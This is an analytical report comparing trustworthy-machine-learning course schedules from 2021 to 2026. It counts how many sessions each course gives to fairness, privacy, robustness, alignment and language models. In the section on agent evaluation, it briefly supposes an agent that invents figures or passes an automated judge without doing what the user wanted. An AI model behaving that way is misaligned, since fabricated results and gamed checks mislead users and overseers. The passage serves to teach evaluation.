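Fairness had no session of its own in fall 2024 either. Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for that term lists "Bias and fairness" as one of seven items in a lecture on evaluation on 1 October. If the lecture time had been divided equally, each item would have had about 11 minutes. The lecture's only reading was a general one on grounding and evaluating language models.

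Agents had three sessions, up from half a session the year before. The first session's reading was about an application that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The second covered evaluation, with a leaderboard that ranks models by how well they call software functions. In the third, two guests presented DSPy and TextGrad, tools for automatically improving a whole application. Grounding and factuality had two sessions, while uncertainty and multimodality had one each.

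| Live sessions | Spring 2021 | Fall 2023 | Fall 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Privacy | 4 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Robustness | 4 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Grounding and uncertainty | 0 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| Alignment, mostly preference training | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Application areas | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Agents and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 4 |
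| **All content sessions** | **16** | **9** | **10** |
| Project sessions | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Overview and background | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The fractions come from classes that covered more than one subject. The 2023 security class, for example, counts half as robustness and half as an application area, because it covered both attacks and the use of language models for security. The table counts healthcare and agents as content, although they are not properties of a trustworthy model, because they took time that the four original subjects might have had. Without application areas, agents and multimodal models, fairness would have 0.17 of 5.5 sessions (3.0%) in 2023 and 0.14 of 5 (2.9%) in 2024.

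None of the 16 sessions in 2021 were about language models, but all 9 in 2023 and all 10 in 2024 were. The course descriptions changed less than the schedules. In fall 2024, Stanford reused a sentence from its 2021 description that promised frequent tutorials by industry experts on fairness, explainability and privacy, but none of the guests scheduled that term had fairness or privacy as a listed topic.

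### Whether fairness lost more than other subjects

Fairness fell from 25% of content sessions in 2021 to 1.9% in 2023 (0.17 of 9). Privacy and robustness also lost their blocks, but each kept 7.4% (0.67 of 9), half a session more than fairness. That difference may overstate privacy's share, because it comes from counting half of a class on influence functions and membership inference as privacy. All four readings for that class were about explaining a model's output by how much each training example affected it, which is what influence functions estimate.

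In its 2023 course description, Stanford named ten topics that the evaluation part of the course would sample: relevance, groundedness, confidence, calibration, uncertainty, explainability, privacy, fairness, toxicity and adversarial attacks. Eight of them appear in the title or topic list of a class other than the 12 October lecture. Fairness appears only in that lecture, and toxicity isn't on the schedule at all. Fairness therefore got somewhat less coverage than privacy and robustness that term.

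By 2024, fairness, privacy and robustness had equal time. Each had one seventh of the same lecture, or 1.4% of the content sessions, and privacy shared its part with unlearning and copyright. In 2021, students had learned how to certify that a model is robust and had read a survey of differential privacy. These topics were the technical core of the old blocks, but neither appears in the 2023 or 2024 schedule.

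At first, interpretability kept more of its place in the course than the other three subjects did. Three of the seven papers listed for the two explainability classes in 2023 had also been on the 2021 reading list. In 2024, explainability shared a single class with data quality for fine-tuning. The explainability reading was a newer paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on breaking down a language model's internal activity into understandable features.

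Between 2021 and 2025, the instructors replaced most of the curriculum. Fairness was one of four subjects that lost their blocks, and the instructors moved what remained of it into a lecture on evaluation. Language models did gain time at the expense of fairness, but saying only that is misleading because three other subjects lost their blocks too. The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause of the changes, because the course description had hardly changed between 2021 and 2022.

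The instructors' own work may also have shaped the new course. Datta's contact address was at TruEra, a software company, in 2023 and at Snowflake, a data company, in 2024. Students in both years used TruLens, an evaluation tool whose code TruEra publishes. An instructor who worked on evaluating language-model applications would have had good reason to teach groundedness and relevance, regardless of how fairness was treated elsewhere.

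### Class time for projects

Student projects took 2 of 20 live meetings in 2021 (10%), 6 of 17 in 2023 (35.3%) and 6 of 18 in 2024 (33.3%). Students presented their proposals, then their progress, then their results. In 2024 they also rehearsed their final presentations over two classes. The project was worth 30% of the grade in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

This growth began before ChatGPT, so language models can't be the only reason that other material lost time. Fairness fell from 4 content sessions to 0.17 in 2023. If it had kept its quarter of the content sessions, it would still have fallen to 2.25, because there were fewer sessions to divide. By this rough calculation, the smaller total accounts for 1.75 of the 3.83 sessions lost (46%), and the change of subjects accounts for the other 2.08 (54%).

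The result depends on counting the labs, which the later schedules don't list. Without the labs, the course had 8 live content lectures in 2021 and 9 in 2023, so the growth of projects explains none of the decline in fairness coverage, although students in 2021 also had recorded lectures. With or without the labs, at least half of the decline came from the choice of subjects.

Some students could also have studied fairness more in their projects than in lectures. A group that tested a medical chatbot for bias, for example, might have spent most of the term on the subject. The schedules don't list project topics, so it's unclear from them how many groups chose fairness.

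### Agents and the meaning of alignment in 2025

No full schedule for fall 2025 has turned up, so its sessions can't be counted. The first homework and the slides for the third lecture show part of what the course covered. In those slides, titled *Agentic AI*, Datta and Mitchell (2025) describe a move from prompting language models in 2023 to agentic AI in 2025. They use the AI company Anthropic's distinction between workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance, and agents, in which the language model decides what to do next.

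The 2025 lecture kept much of the material from 2023. It covered document retrieval and the same three checks: whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. None of the slides is about fairness or privacy, but one lecture is too little evidence to conclude that the whole course left them out.

The slides call an agent "aligned" if its goals, plans and actions fit together. Datta and Mitchell call their set of measures the agent's GPA, for goal, plan and action. Suppose a user asks for a chart of a company's revenue over five years. Plan quality would be poor if the agent's plan included no step for finding the figures. Plan adherence would be poor if the agent planned to look up the figures but then invented them, and goal fulfilment would be poor if the chart showed profit instead of revenue.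 Two further measures cover logical consistency and efficiency.

For the homework, students ran a system in which a planner and an executor coordinated other agents, such as one that searched the web and one that drew charts. They read records of what the system did and labelled its failures by hand. A language model then scored the system on the GPA measures, and the students compared the model's scores with their labels. Finally, they changed the system's prompts or design and ran it again.

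This is alignment in the sense of getting a system to do what its user asks, which Jha and colleagues would call task reliability. The measures treat the user's request as the goal. They don't test whether the request was a poor proxy for what the user wanted, or whether training gave the model a different goal from the intended one. An agent could also score well while efficiently carrying out a harmful request. The homework comes closest to the wider alignment problem when students check the automated judge, because an agent could pass the judge's check without doing what the user wanted.

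The 2024 edition had used the word "alignment" differently. A lecture on grounding listed alignment among the ways to produce grounded answers. Another class covered the quality of data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and its reading was *What makes good data for alignment?* That half session on preference training accounts for most of the 0.64 alignment sessions in the table. The rest comes from an item in the evaluation lecture called "Safety and alignment", which has to be recorded as alignment of an unspecified kind. Little, if any, of the rise from zero in 2021 therefore comes from teaching about AI systems with the wrong goals.

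Searches found no 2026 edition of CS 329T. In February 2026 the course's home page still had the fall 2024 description, even though the course had also run in 2025, so the lack of a 2026 listing there is weak evidence that the course had ended. Stanford's autumn 2026 course on agentic systems, CS 329Z, covered TextGrad in one class, as CS 329T had two years earlier, but it is a separate course.

### Catastrophic risk

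No class title or topic in the three full schedules refers to catastrophic risk. The security class of 5 October 2023 comes closest, because one of its two guests, Zifan Wang, came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The other guest was Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind. The listed topics were adversarial attacks, the use of language models for security, and ideas for evaluation projects.

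These topics belong to robustness and security, and a guest's employer is not enough to classify the class differently. Wang may still have mentioned catastrophic risk. If Wang taught half of the class and covered only that subject, it would have had 0.5 of 9 content sessions, or 5.6%. In 2024 the only item that might have included it was "Safety and alignment", which had one seventh of a lecture, or 1.4% of the content sessions. The course moved entirely to language models, and catastrophic risk had no session of its own in either year.

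## Other courses taught before and after ChatGPT

Five other courses have schedules from before and after they began covering language models, and none changed as completely as Stanford's. They are the seminar at British Columbia, a course that Minhao Cheng taught first in Hong Kong and then at Penn State, ETH Zurich's course on trustworthy AI, and two courses at Illinois. The instructors kept most of their sessions, so the ones they removed to make room for language models are easier to identify.

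### British Columbia

In early 2021, the University of British Columbia's course spent one week on fairness and another on industrial perspectives, ethics and law. The class met once a week, and in most weeks students presented two research papers. The table omits guest lectures with no stated subject and a 2025 week left open for topics of interest.

| Content sessions | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | What happened |
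|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | One week cut, half a week on jailbreaking added |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Gained half of a legal week |
| Fairness | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Absorbed into a shared week in 2022 |
| Ethics, law, society and industry | 1 | 1.67 | 1.17 | Regrouped twice |
| Grounding of language models | 0 | 0 | 1 | New |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | New |
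| **All content sessions** | **6** | **6** | **7** | |

Fairness may have lost time at UBC before ChatGPT's release. In March 2022, eight months before the release, UBC taught "Fairness, Ethics, and Law" in a single week. Splitting that week equally among the three subjects reduces fairness from 1 of 6 sessions (16.7%) to 0.33 of 6 (5.6%). This may exaggerate the loss, because the schedule doesn't name the week's two papers and both could have been about fairness. If the whole week counts, fairness kept 1 of 6 sessions in 2022 and had 1 of 7 (14.3%) in 2025.

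UBC's 2022 and 2025 schedules each have twelve meetings, three of which differ. UBC removed the weeks on robustness in software systems and industrial perspectives, and the presentations of a homework assignment to program a simple classifier. It added a week on whether language models' answers are grounded and factual, one on alignment and jailbreaking, and one on privacy and intellectual property law. None of the removed weeks was about fairness. The legal week may have had little to do with chatbots, since the 2025 course overview refers to a worldwide push to regulate machine learning.

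The alignment and jailbreaking week is the only class in these five courses with "alignment" in its title. Counting half of that week as alignment gives the subject 0.5 of 7 sessions (7.1%). Jailbreaks are attempts to get past the behaviour that preference training instils, so the pairing suggests that "alignment" meant preference training here, though the schedule lists no readings that would settle this.

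### Minhao Cheng's course in Hong Kong and at Penn State

Cheng taught *COMP 6211I Trustworthy Machine Learning* at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The term began on 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but the course's content belongs with the earlier courses because no class title mentions language models and only one of the 45 listed readings has them in its title.

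The Penn State edition, *IST 597* (2026), has a tentative schedule with no dates.

| Content sessions | Spring 2023 | Spring 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, defences and verification | 7 | 7 | Unchanged |
| "Safety" (physical attacks) | 1 | 0 | Cut |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 6 | 5 | One session absorbed into another |
| Interpretability | 2 | 2 | Unchanged |
| Fairness | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
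| Uncertainty | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Language-model security | 0 | 1 | New |
| Unlearning | 0 | 1 | New |
| Watermarking | 0 | 1 | New |
| **All content sessions** | **18** | **19** | |

Fairness kept its session, but its share fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.3%, because the course got longer. The three papers stayed the same. One is *Fairness through Awareness*, which Stanford's students also read in 2021. Another shows that image-labelling models can exaggerate the link between gender and activities such as cooking, and the third finds human-like biases in word embeddings.

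Cheng made room elsewhere by combining the 2023 course's separate classes on data extraction attacks and privacy attacks into one class, which covers all five of their papers in the 2026 schedule. Cheng also dropped the exam, which took up a class in 2023, and raised the project from 35% to 50% of the grade. The 2026 schedule also has one more meeting than the 2023 schedule and a new background class on generative models, which the table excludes.

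Both papers in the dropped "Safety" class were about robustness, not alignment. One was about making objects that a classifier misidentifies from many angles, and the other was about a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from software that detects people. If that class counts as robustness, robustness had 8 of 18 sessions (44.4%) in 2023. It had 8 of 19 (42.1%) in 2026 if language-model security counts too.

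The comparison is least certain for the three new classes, because they have no slides or readings. Only the security class is clearly about language models.

### ETH Zurich

ETH Zurich's course is the clearest case of one that removed fairness while adding language models. Fairness had been a recent addition. In fall 2020 the course listed interpretation of neural networks and probabilistic programming among its topics, but neither fairness nor privacy. A year later it no longer listed interpretation or probabilistic programming, and it had one lecture on fairness and one on federated learning. Eight of the other nine content lectures reused recordings from 2020.

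The table follows ETH's own division of the later courses into parts, which puts AI regulation under privacy in 2023 and 2024.

| Content sessions | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Older material compressed, language models added |
| Privacy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | One lecture replaced |
| Fairness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Cut |
| General lecture on language models | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Replaced by specialised lectures |
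| Provenance, evaluation and governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | New |
| **All content sessions** | **11** | **12** | **12** | **12** | |
| Language-model sessions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |

ETH Zurich's course expanded its coverage of fairness before dropping the subject. By fall 2023 it had two fairness lectures, one on individual fairness and one on group fairness, which compares how a model treats different groups. It covered language models in a single lecture on 20 December, the last of the term. The 2024 edition followed nearly the same plan. According to its description, the course would discuss "Robustness, Privacy and Fairness of Foundation Models", which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

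In 2025, ETH Zurich replaced both fairness lectures and the general lecture on language models with lectures on watermarks and on evaluation, and a guest lecture on AI governance from the company LatticeFlow. It kept six lectures on robustness, fitting the older material into five and using the other for attacks on language models. It also kept three lectures on privacy, but replaced the one on regulation and synthetic data with one on language-model privacy.

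ETH Zurich thus updated its material on robustness and privacy for language models, but not its material on fairness. In 2024, the course description opened by describing the challenge as making models "reliable, secure, robust, and fair", and the 2025 version replaced fairness with privacy. The evaluation lecture may have included tests for bias, but fairness does not appear in the lecture titles or the detailed list of topics.

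ETH cut its time on fairness almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Before then, it had added language models without reducing fairness, so a comparison that ended in 2024 would have missed the change.

### Two courses at Illinois

Ravi Iyer taught ECE 598, the engineering course on dependable AI, in both 2021 and 2023. Bo Li's CS 498 became the University of Illinois' *CS 442* (2023), a regular course with much the same content. In the table, federated learning falls under privacy, as it does in the table of earlier courses, and robustness shares a category with smaller subjects such as uncertainty.

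| Content sessions | ECE 598, fall 2021 | ECE 598, fall 2023 | Li, spring 2021 | Li, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness and other subjects | 15.5 | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| **All content sessions** | **23** | **22** | **15** | **15** |
| Language-model sessions | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

ECE 598 at the University of Illinois had four guest lectures in 2021, including one on bias and fairness in healthcare and one on explaining a model's decisions after it has made them. It had two in 2023, both on other subjects, so fairness and interpretability each lost one session. Coverage of privacy did not change. The drop in outside speakers may be as good an explanation for the loss of the healthcare lecture as the arrival of language models.

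The University of Illinois kept its two regular fairness classes in 2023 but changed their main papers. In 2021, the class on assessing bias used *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which Stanford also assigned that spring, and a study of fairness software. In 2023, it used a paper on social biases in language models instead. The other class's main paper was on the fairness of chest X-ray classifiers, so the course still covered healthcare without the guest.

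That class on bias is one of four sessions on language models among the 22 in the 2023 course (18.2%). The first two sessions of the term covered the dependability of language models and how to validate them. The remaining one covered uncertainty and included a paper about measuring it in generated text. The instructor added classes about language models and also updated existing subjects to include them.

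Li's course is harder to interpret. It had one fairness session in spring 2021 but none in 2020, so the lack of one in 2023 could be a return to the earlier plan. The 2023 course added a talk on explanations and two classes near the end of term, one on making image-generating models robust and the other on foundation models and their "diverse trustworthy issues". The foundation models class may have included fairness, in which case Li did not drop the subject. The term began in January 2023, so Li may have planned that class before ChatGPT's release.

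### Singapore

Only the fall 2023 edition of the National University of Singapore's *CS5562* (2023) has a public schedule, so the course can't be compared in the same way. After an overview, Reza Shokri gave three weeks to robustness, four to privacy, two to fairness and two to federated learning. If the federated learning weeks are split among their listed subjects, privacy gets 5 of 11 content sessions (45.5%), robustness 3.5 (31.8%) and fairness 2.5 (22.7%). The course had no week on language models or alignment, though it ran in the fall after ChatGPT's release.

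The National University of Singapore's *Teacher Report* contains student feedback on two earlier editions of the course, taught in the first semesters of 2021/22 and 2022/23 to classes of 16 and 24 students. Students in the first class mentioned difficult robustness assignments and an interactive lecture on federated learning. One student in the second wanted clearer links between data poisoning and adversarial examples, and between older ideas of anonymity and differential privacy. All of these topics are on the 2023 schedule, so the robustness and privacy parts probably changed little. The comments don't show how much the earlier classes covered fairness.

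Singapore's course still spent two full weeks on fairness after ChatGPT. But it left out language models, so it doesn't show whether Shokri would have kept both weeks after adding them.

### How much fairness lost

The next table compares each course's last countable edition before it took up language models with its latest countable edition. For Cheng's course, the earlier edition is from spring 2023.

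| Course | Fairness before | Fairness after | Language-model sessions after | What happened to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2022 and 2025 | 0.33 of 6 (5.6%) | 0.33 of 7 (4.8%) | 2 | Diluted |
| Cheng, 2023 and 2026 | 1 of 18 (5.6%) | 1 of 19 (5.3%) | 1 | Diluted |
| ETH Zurich, 2021 and 2025 | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 0 of 12 | 4 | Cut, after rising to 2 |
| Illinois ECE 598, 2021 and 2023 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 4 | One guest lecture cut |
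| Li at Illinois, 2021 and 2023 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 | 0 or 1 | Cut or absorbed |
| **Total** | **6.33 of 73 (8.7%)** | **3.33 of 75 (4.4%)** | **11 or 12** | |

Fairness lost about half of its sessions across the five courses, a larger share than robustness lost, while interpretability stayed at 7 sessions and privacy rose from 11.5 to 13. In the four courses other than ECE 598, robustness fell from 29 sessions to 25.5 (12.1%), counting Cheng's sessions on physical attacks and language-model security. Most of that drop was at ETH, which had reduced robustness by 2023.

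Most of the time for language models could not have come from fairness, because the courses had spent so little time on it. Even if every lost fairness session had gone to language models, those sessions would make up only 3 of the 11 or 12 new ones, or 4 if ETH's count starts from its peak of two fairness lectures. The rest came from other material or from classes that kept their subject and changed their examples. At British Columbia, the instructor gave up a robustness week and a homework session, and at Penn State, Cheng merged two privacy classes.

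The claim that language models displaced fairness best fits ETH, where the two changes happened in the same year and other subjects kept their time. It also fits Stanford, though privacy, robustness and interpretability lost their blocks there too. It doesn't fit British Columbia or Cheng's course. The two Illinois courses each lost a single session, and bringing back one guest lecture would raise the combined total after the change from 3.33 to 4.33. Five courses are far too few to estimate how common displacement is.

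Comparing unrelated courses by name could exaggerate the decline in fairness teaching. Lehigh University's *CSE 398/498* was called "Adversarial Machine Learning" in spring 2023 and "Trustworthy Machine Learning" a year later. A renamed course that still focused on attacks would add little or no fairness teaching to the later group and lower its average.

### Whether one unchanged session is stability or neglect

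All 43 papers on Cheng's 2026 schedule were already on the 2023 one. The three papers for the fairness class all date from 2017 or earlier, and none is about the large language models that students now use. This doesn't show that Cheng neglected fairness in particular, because Cheng added no papers on attacks or interpretability either.

The choice of new classes is better evidence of Cheng's priorities. Language-model security, unlearning and watermarking all extend the course's coverage of security and privacy, not fairness. This fits the course description, which presents the subject as security and privacy and shares much of its wording with the University of Toronto's *CSC2559H*. Fairness was already marginal before Cheng added any class on language models. The opening slides from 2023, HKUST's *Lecture 0*, list seven trust topics but omit fairness and uncertainty, though each had a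 class that term.

Fairness also seems to have lower priority at the University of British Columbia. The learning objectives for its *Electrical Engineering Seminar and Special Problems* include quality assurance, attacks and defences, and explainability, but not fairness. The 2025 overview drops the word "fairness" from its summary of the course, which now refers to systems that are "reliable, secure, explainable, ethical" and compliant with the law. That change is weak evidence of lower priority, because the summary also dropped "privacy" even though the course gave that topic more class time.

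Fairness is better described as a stable low priority in Cheng's course. It had one session, the least a subject can have without sharing a class or being dropped, so the session count can't show a small loss of interest. The readings can reveal more. ECE 598 had one fewer fairness session in 2023 than in 2021, but its students read about bias in language models, while Cheng's students had the same number of sessions and the same papers as three years earlier.

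## Course schedules from 2024 to 2026

Sixteen combined courses taught between fall 2024 and summer 2026 have schedules detailed enough to count. Ten had at least one full session on fairness, and eleven had at least one on privacy. Two appear to have had a full session on preference training. None had a full session that was clearly about the wider alignment problem, and no class title mentions catastrophic risk. In the median course, 22.5% of content sessions were about language models.

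### The sample and the count

Five of the sixteen schedules are the latest countable editions of courses already described, at Simon Fraser, Stanford, British Columbia, Penn State and ETH Zurich. The other eleven came from web searches. Among these, Penn organised its course around four technical topics, while Tandon (2025), in *Lecture 1A*, set aside three weeks of a University of Arizona course for an introduction to language models. Gittens (2025), in *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning*, made language model alignment one of five areas in a course at Rensselaer, alongside fairness.

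Two more courses are at the University of Southern California (USC). Zhao (2025) planned *CSCI 699* as a seminar on bias, privacy and safety in large pretrained models. Razaviyayn and Sharan taught privacy, robustness and fairness as problems in optimisation, the mathematics used to train models. Fioretto, who taught the 2021 course at Syracuse, now teaches a seminar on responsible AI at the University of Virginia. Ninghao Liu's *CSCI 8265* (2024) at the University of Georgia was mostly about interpretability.

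Privacy took the most time in three courses: Razaviyayn and Sharan's, Bagdasarian's *CS 690* at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch's at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The dates for the CISPA course come from Boenisch (2025). TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concentrated on verification and reinforcement learning. The course at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) covered only robustness and interpretability.

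| Course and term | Content sessions | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Alignment, any kind | Other | Language-model sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, spring 2026 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Tandon, Arizona, spring 2025 (weeks) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gittens, Rensselaer, fall 2025 (introductory lectures) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
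| Fioretto, Virginia, spring 2025 | 25 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Zhao, USC, spring 2025 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 or more |
| Razaviyayn and Sharan, USC, fall 2025 | 12 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagdasarian, Massachusetts, fall 2025 | 18 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Boenisch, CISPA, summer 2025 | 9 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Liu, Georgia, fall 2024 | 24 | 6.33 | 1.67 | 4.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
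| TU Graz, summer 2026 | 11 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| UCSD, spring 2025 (weeks) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Simon Fraser, spring 2025 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Stanford CS 329T, fall 2024 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.29 | 10 |
| UBC, spring 2025 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.17 | 2 |
| Cheng, Penn State, spring 2026 | 19 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
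| ETH Zurich, fall 2025 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Three rows are less exact than the rest because Arizona and UCSD published plans by week and Rensselaer's row covers only the instructor's five introductory lectures. As in the earlier tables, robustness includes attacks and security, and privacy includes model stealing and federated learning. The "Other" column includes uncertainty at Penn and misinformation in Zhao's seminar. Simon Fraser's row uses the course's own privacy heading, which includes watermarking.

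The count for Zhao's seminar is a minimum because it includes only the three classes whose titles mention language models or large pretrained models, though the whole seminar is about them. Counting all eleven sessions would leave the median at 22.5%. The websites for the Virginia, Massachusetts and UCSD courses, and for Razaviyayn and Sharan's course, give no year, but their weekdays and dates match 2025.

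The next table shows how many of the sixteen courses covered each subject.

| Subject | One session or more | Part of a session only | None identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Preference training, certain or probable | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Alignment of an unspecified kind | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| The wider alignment problem | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 16 |

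Fairness and privacy appear in almost the same number of courses, but privacy gets nearly twice the time. On average, the sixteen courses spend 21.5% of their lecture time on privacy and 11.3% on fairness. A few courses spend a lot of time on fairness, which raises its average above the median of 7.3%.

The ten schedules from before 2023 had a mean fairness share of 14.9% and a median of 9.4%. Both figures are lower in the newer schedules, but the drops are small compared with the differences between courses, and the two groups come from mostly different universities. Fairness sessions are missing from 4 of the 16 newer courses (25%), about the same share as in the earlier group (3 of 10, or 30%). Eleven of the sixteen newer courses are in the United States, and all of the courses have public schedules, so neither group is a random sample.

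### Pennsylvania

Penn's tentative schedule for spring 2026 has 28 meetings, 18 of them on new material. Of those 18, four cover robustness (including one on jailbreaking), four cover uncertainty, four cover explanation, two cover distribution shift, and one covers neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The other three are about reinforcement learning and preference training. The first of these is a background class and is classed as machine learning review under the counting rules, which leaves 17 content sessions, two of them (11.8%) on preference training. No class title mentions fairness or privacy.

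The instructors of Penn's course, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur, added language models to existing subjects. According to the course description, every section will combine general techniques with their use in generative AI, and the schedule shows this in two units. The robustness unit starts with adversarial examples, then covers robust training, formal verification, and jailbreaking. The uncertainty unit covers conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, and ends with uncertainty in language models. Including the two classes on preference training, language models take up 4 of 17 sessions (23.5%).

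An earlier edition of the course may have covered fairness. Bastani and Alur (2024), in *CIS 7000*, described a course of the same name with four modules and a homework assignment for each, but did not name the modules. The reading list for that edition, the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 7000* (2024), has 43 papers ordered by subject: 11 on robustness and distribution shift, 11 on uncertainty, 9 on fairness, 10 on interpretability and 2 on neurosymbolic learning.

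The four large groups would fit a course with four modules. In 2026 the four topics were robustness, uncertainty, interpretability and AI alignment, so preference training may well have replaced a fairness module. Penn's 2026 reading list doesn't show whether it did, because the list was evidently left over from 2024. It has the same 43 papers, and none of them is about preference training, although the 2026 schedule has two classes on the subject.

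This does not prove that Penn cut fairness, because no dated schedule for the 2024 edition has turned up, and Bastani and Alur may have listed papers on subjects they had no time to teach. The 2024 edition also had no exams, whereas the 2026 schedule gives four meetings to two midterms and their review classes, as many as it gives to the whole unit on uncertainty. If fairness did lose a module, the exams may have been as much of a cause as preference training.

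Neither reading list has a paper mainly about privacy, so there is no similar sign that it was cut. Bastani knows fairness well, as an author of three of the nine papers. That spring, Penn students could also take *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230*, which Kearns (2026) describes as a course on the social and human problems that algorithms can cause. Bastani and Alur might reasonably have left fairness to that course, but they don't give this as a reason in their course description.

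### Rensselaer

Gittens gave one of the five introductory lectures to alignment and one to fairness, or 20% each. No earlier edition of the course has turned up, so it's unclear whether alignment was an addition and, if so, what was cut or shortened to make room for it. The course shows that an instructor can cover both subjects in one term.

The boundary between alignment and fairness is hard to draw. Gittens calls an AI system well aligned when its behaviour follows human norms, which include avoiding bias. Fairness covers unequal predictions for different groups, whether caused by unrepresentative data or the choice of algorithm. A test of whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes would fall under alignment, and a test of whether a loan model rejects more women would fall under fairness. Both tests are about bias, so a count by titles alone could miss some fairness teaching.

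The time students spent on each subject depended mostly on their own choices. According to the syllabus for Rensselaer's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, students choose what to present from a list of about 40 papers. Each seminar consists of a presentation of about 45 minutes and 20 minutes of discussion, so a 110-minute class has time for only one full seminar. The seminars are worth 60% of the grade.

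### Teaching what a language model is

Tandon's plan for Arizona spends three of its twelve weeks introducing language models, two each on privacy, robustness and fairness, and three on student projects. The introduction is mostly about how the models work and what they can do. Its nine papers begin with the one that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The rest cover early GPT models, then scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, and prompts that make a model reason in steps.

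None of the nine papers is mainly about whether to trust a language model. Tandon listed bias, privacy, misuse and false answers among the models' limitations, but only on one slide of the opening lecture in a three-week module. The module is therefore background, like the refresher at Simon Fraser, and fairness has 2 of the 6 content weeks (33.3%). If the module counted as content, fairness would fall to 2 of 9 weeks (22.2%) and language models would rise from none to 3 of 9 (33.3%).

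Background like this can take time from trust subjects without counting as a language-model session. Tandon's diagram of the course shows four desirable features of a model: privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability. Only explainability has no module, and there is no earlier edition to show whether the introduction to language models displaced it. Fairness may also have been at some risk of losing time, because it comes last in the plan, after the project presentations.

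Liu's course at Georgia spent even more time on background, with 11 classes on types of model alongside 24 content sessions. The 11 included 2 on large language models and 3 on word embeddings and language processing. Liu spread these classes through the term. For example, the two on large language models came shortly before students presented papers on explaining models that process text. Zhao's seminar had one background week on large pretrained models, before the week on bias in them.

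*B9145*, an undated course at Columbia University, has ten meetings after its overview. Three are mainly about building language models and cover pre-training and preference training, reasoning, and training data and scaling laws. Three are on distribution shift, one is on uncertainty, and three are on choosing which data to collect, the last of which also covers moderation of language models. No meeting title mentions fairness or privacy.

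The table omits the Columbia course because its year is unknown. Namkoong (2023), in *B9145*, called an earlier edition "Reliable Statistical Learning" and warned that models trained in the standard way can perform poorly on minority groups. The undated course, on "trustworthy AI", may still discuss this problem under distribution shift, where a model that works on average can fail on a group rare in its training data.

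### Courses where fairness is still prominent

Fairness takes up at least 18% of the content sessions in six of the sixteen courses. Two of the six, at Arizona and Rensselaer, have only rough plans. The other four are Fioretto's, Zhao's, Liu's, and Razaviyayn and Sharan's.

Fioretto's seminar at Virginia is the clearest case, because it gave fairness a large share and included language models in the subject. Students led six classes on fairness, six on safety and six on privacy. The fairness classes covered sources of bias, statistical measures, trade-offs and policy, and two dealt with language models, one on toxicity and bias and the other on fairness. The safety classes covered distribution shift, poisoned data, adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Counting the introductory lectures and a class that paired fairness with privacy, fairness had 8 of 25 sessions (32.0%).

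Fairness had slightly less time in spring 2024 than in 2025. Fioretto planned the same six student-led classes in 2024 but no introductory lecture on fairness alone, so the subject had 7 of 26 sessions (26.9%). The 2025 schedule added that lecture and moved two classes on machine unlearning off the calendar, listing them as undated extras. One of the two was about language models, so language-model sessions fell from 7 to 6. At ETH Zurich, by contrast, the instructors kept robustness and privacy, added language models and dropped fairness.

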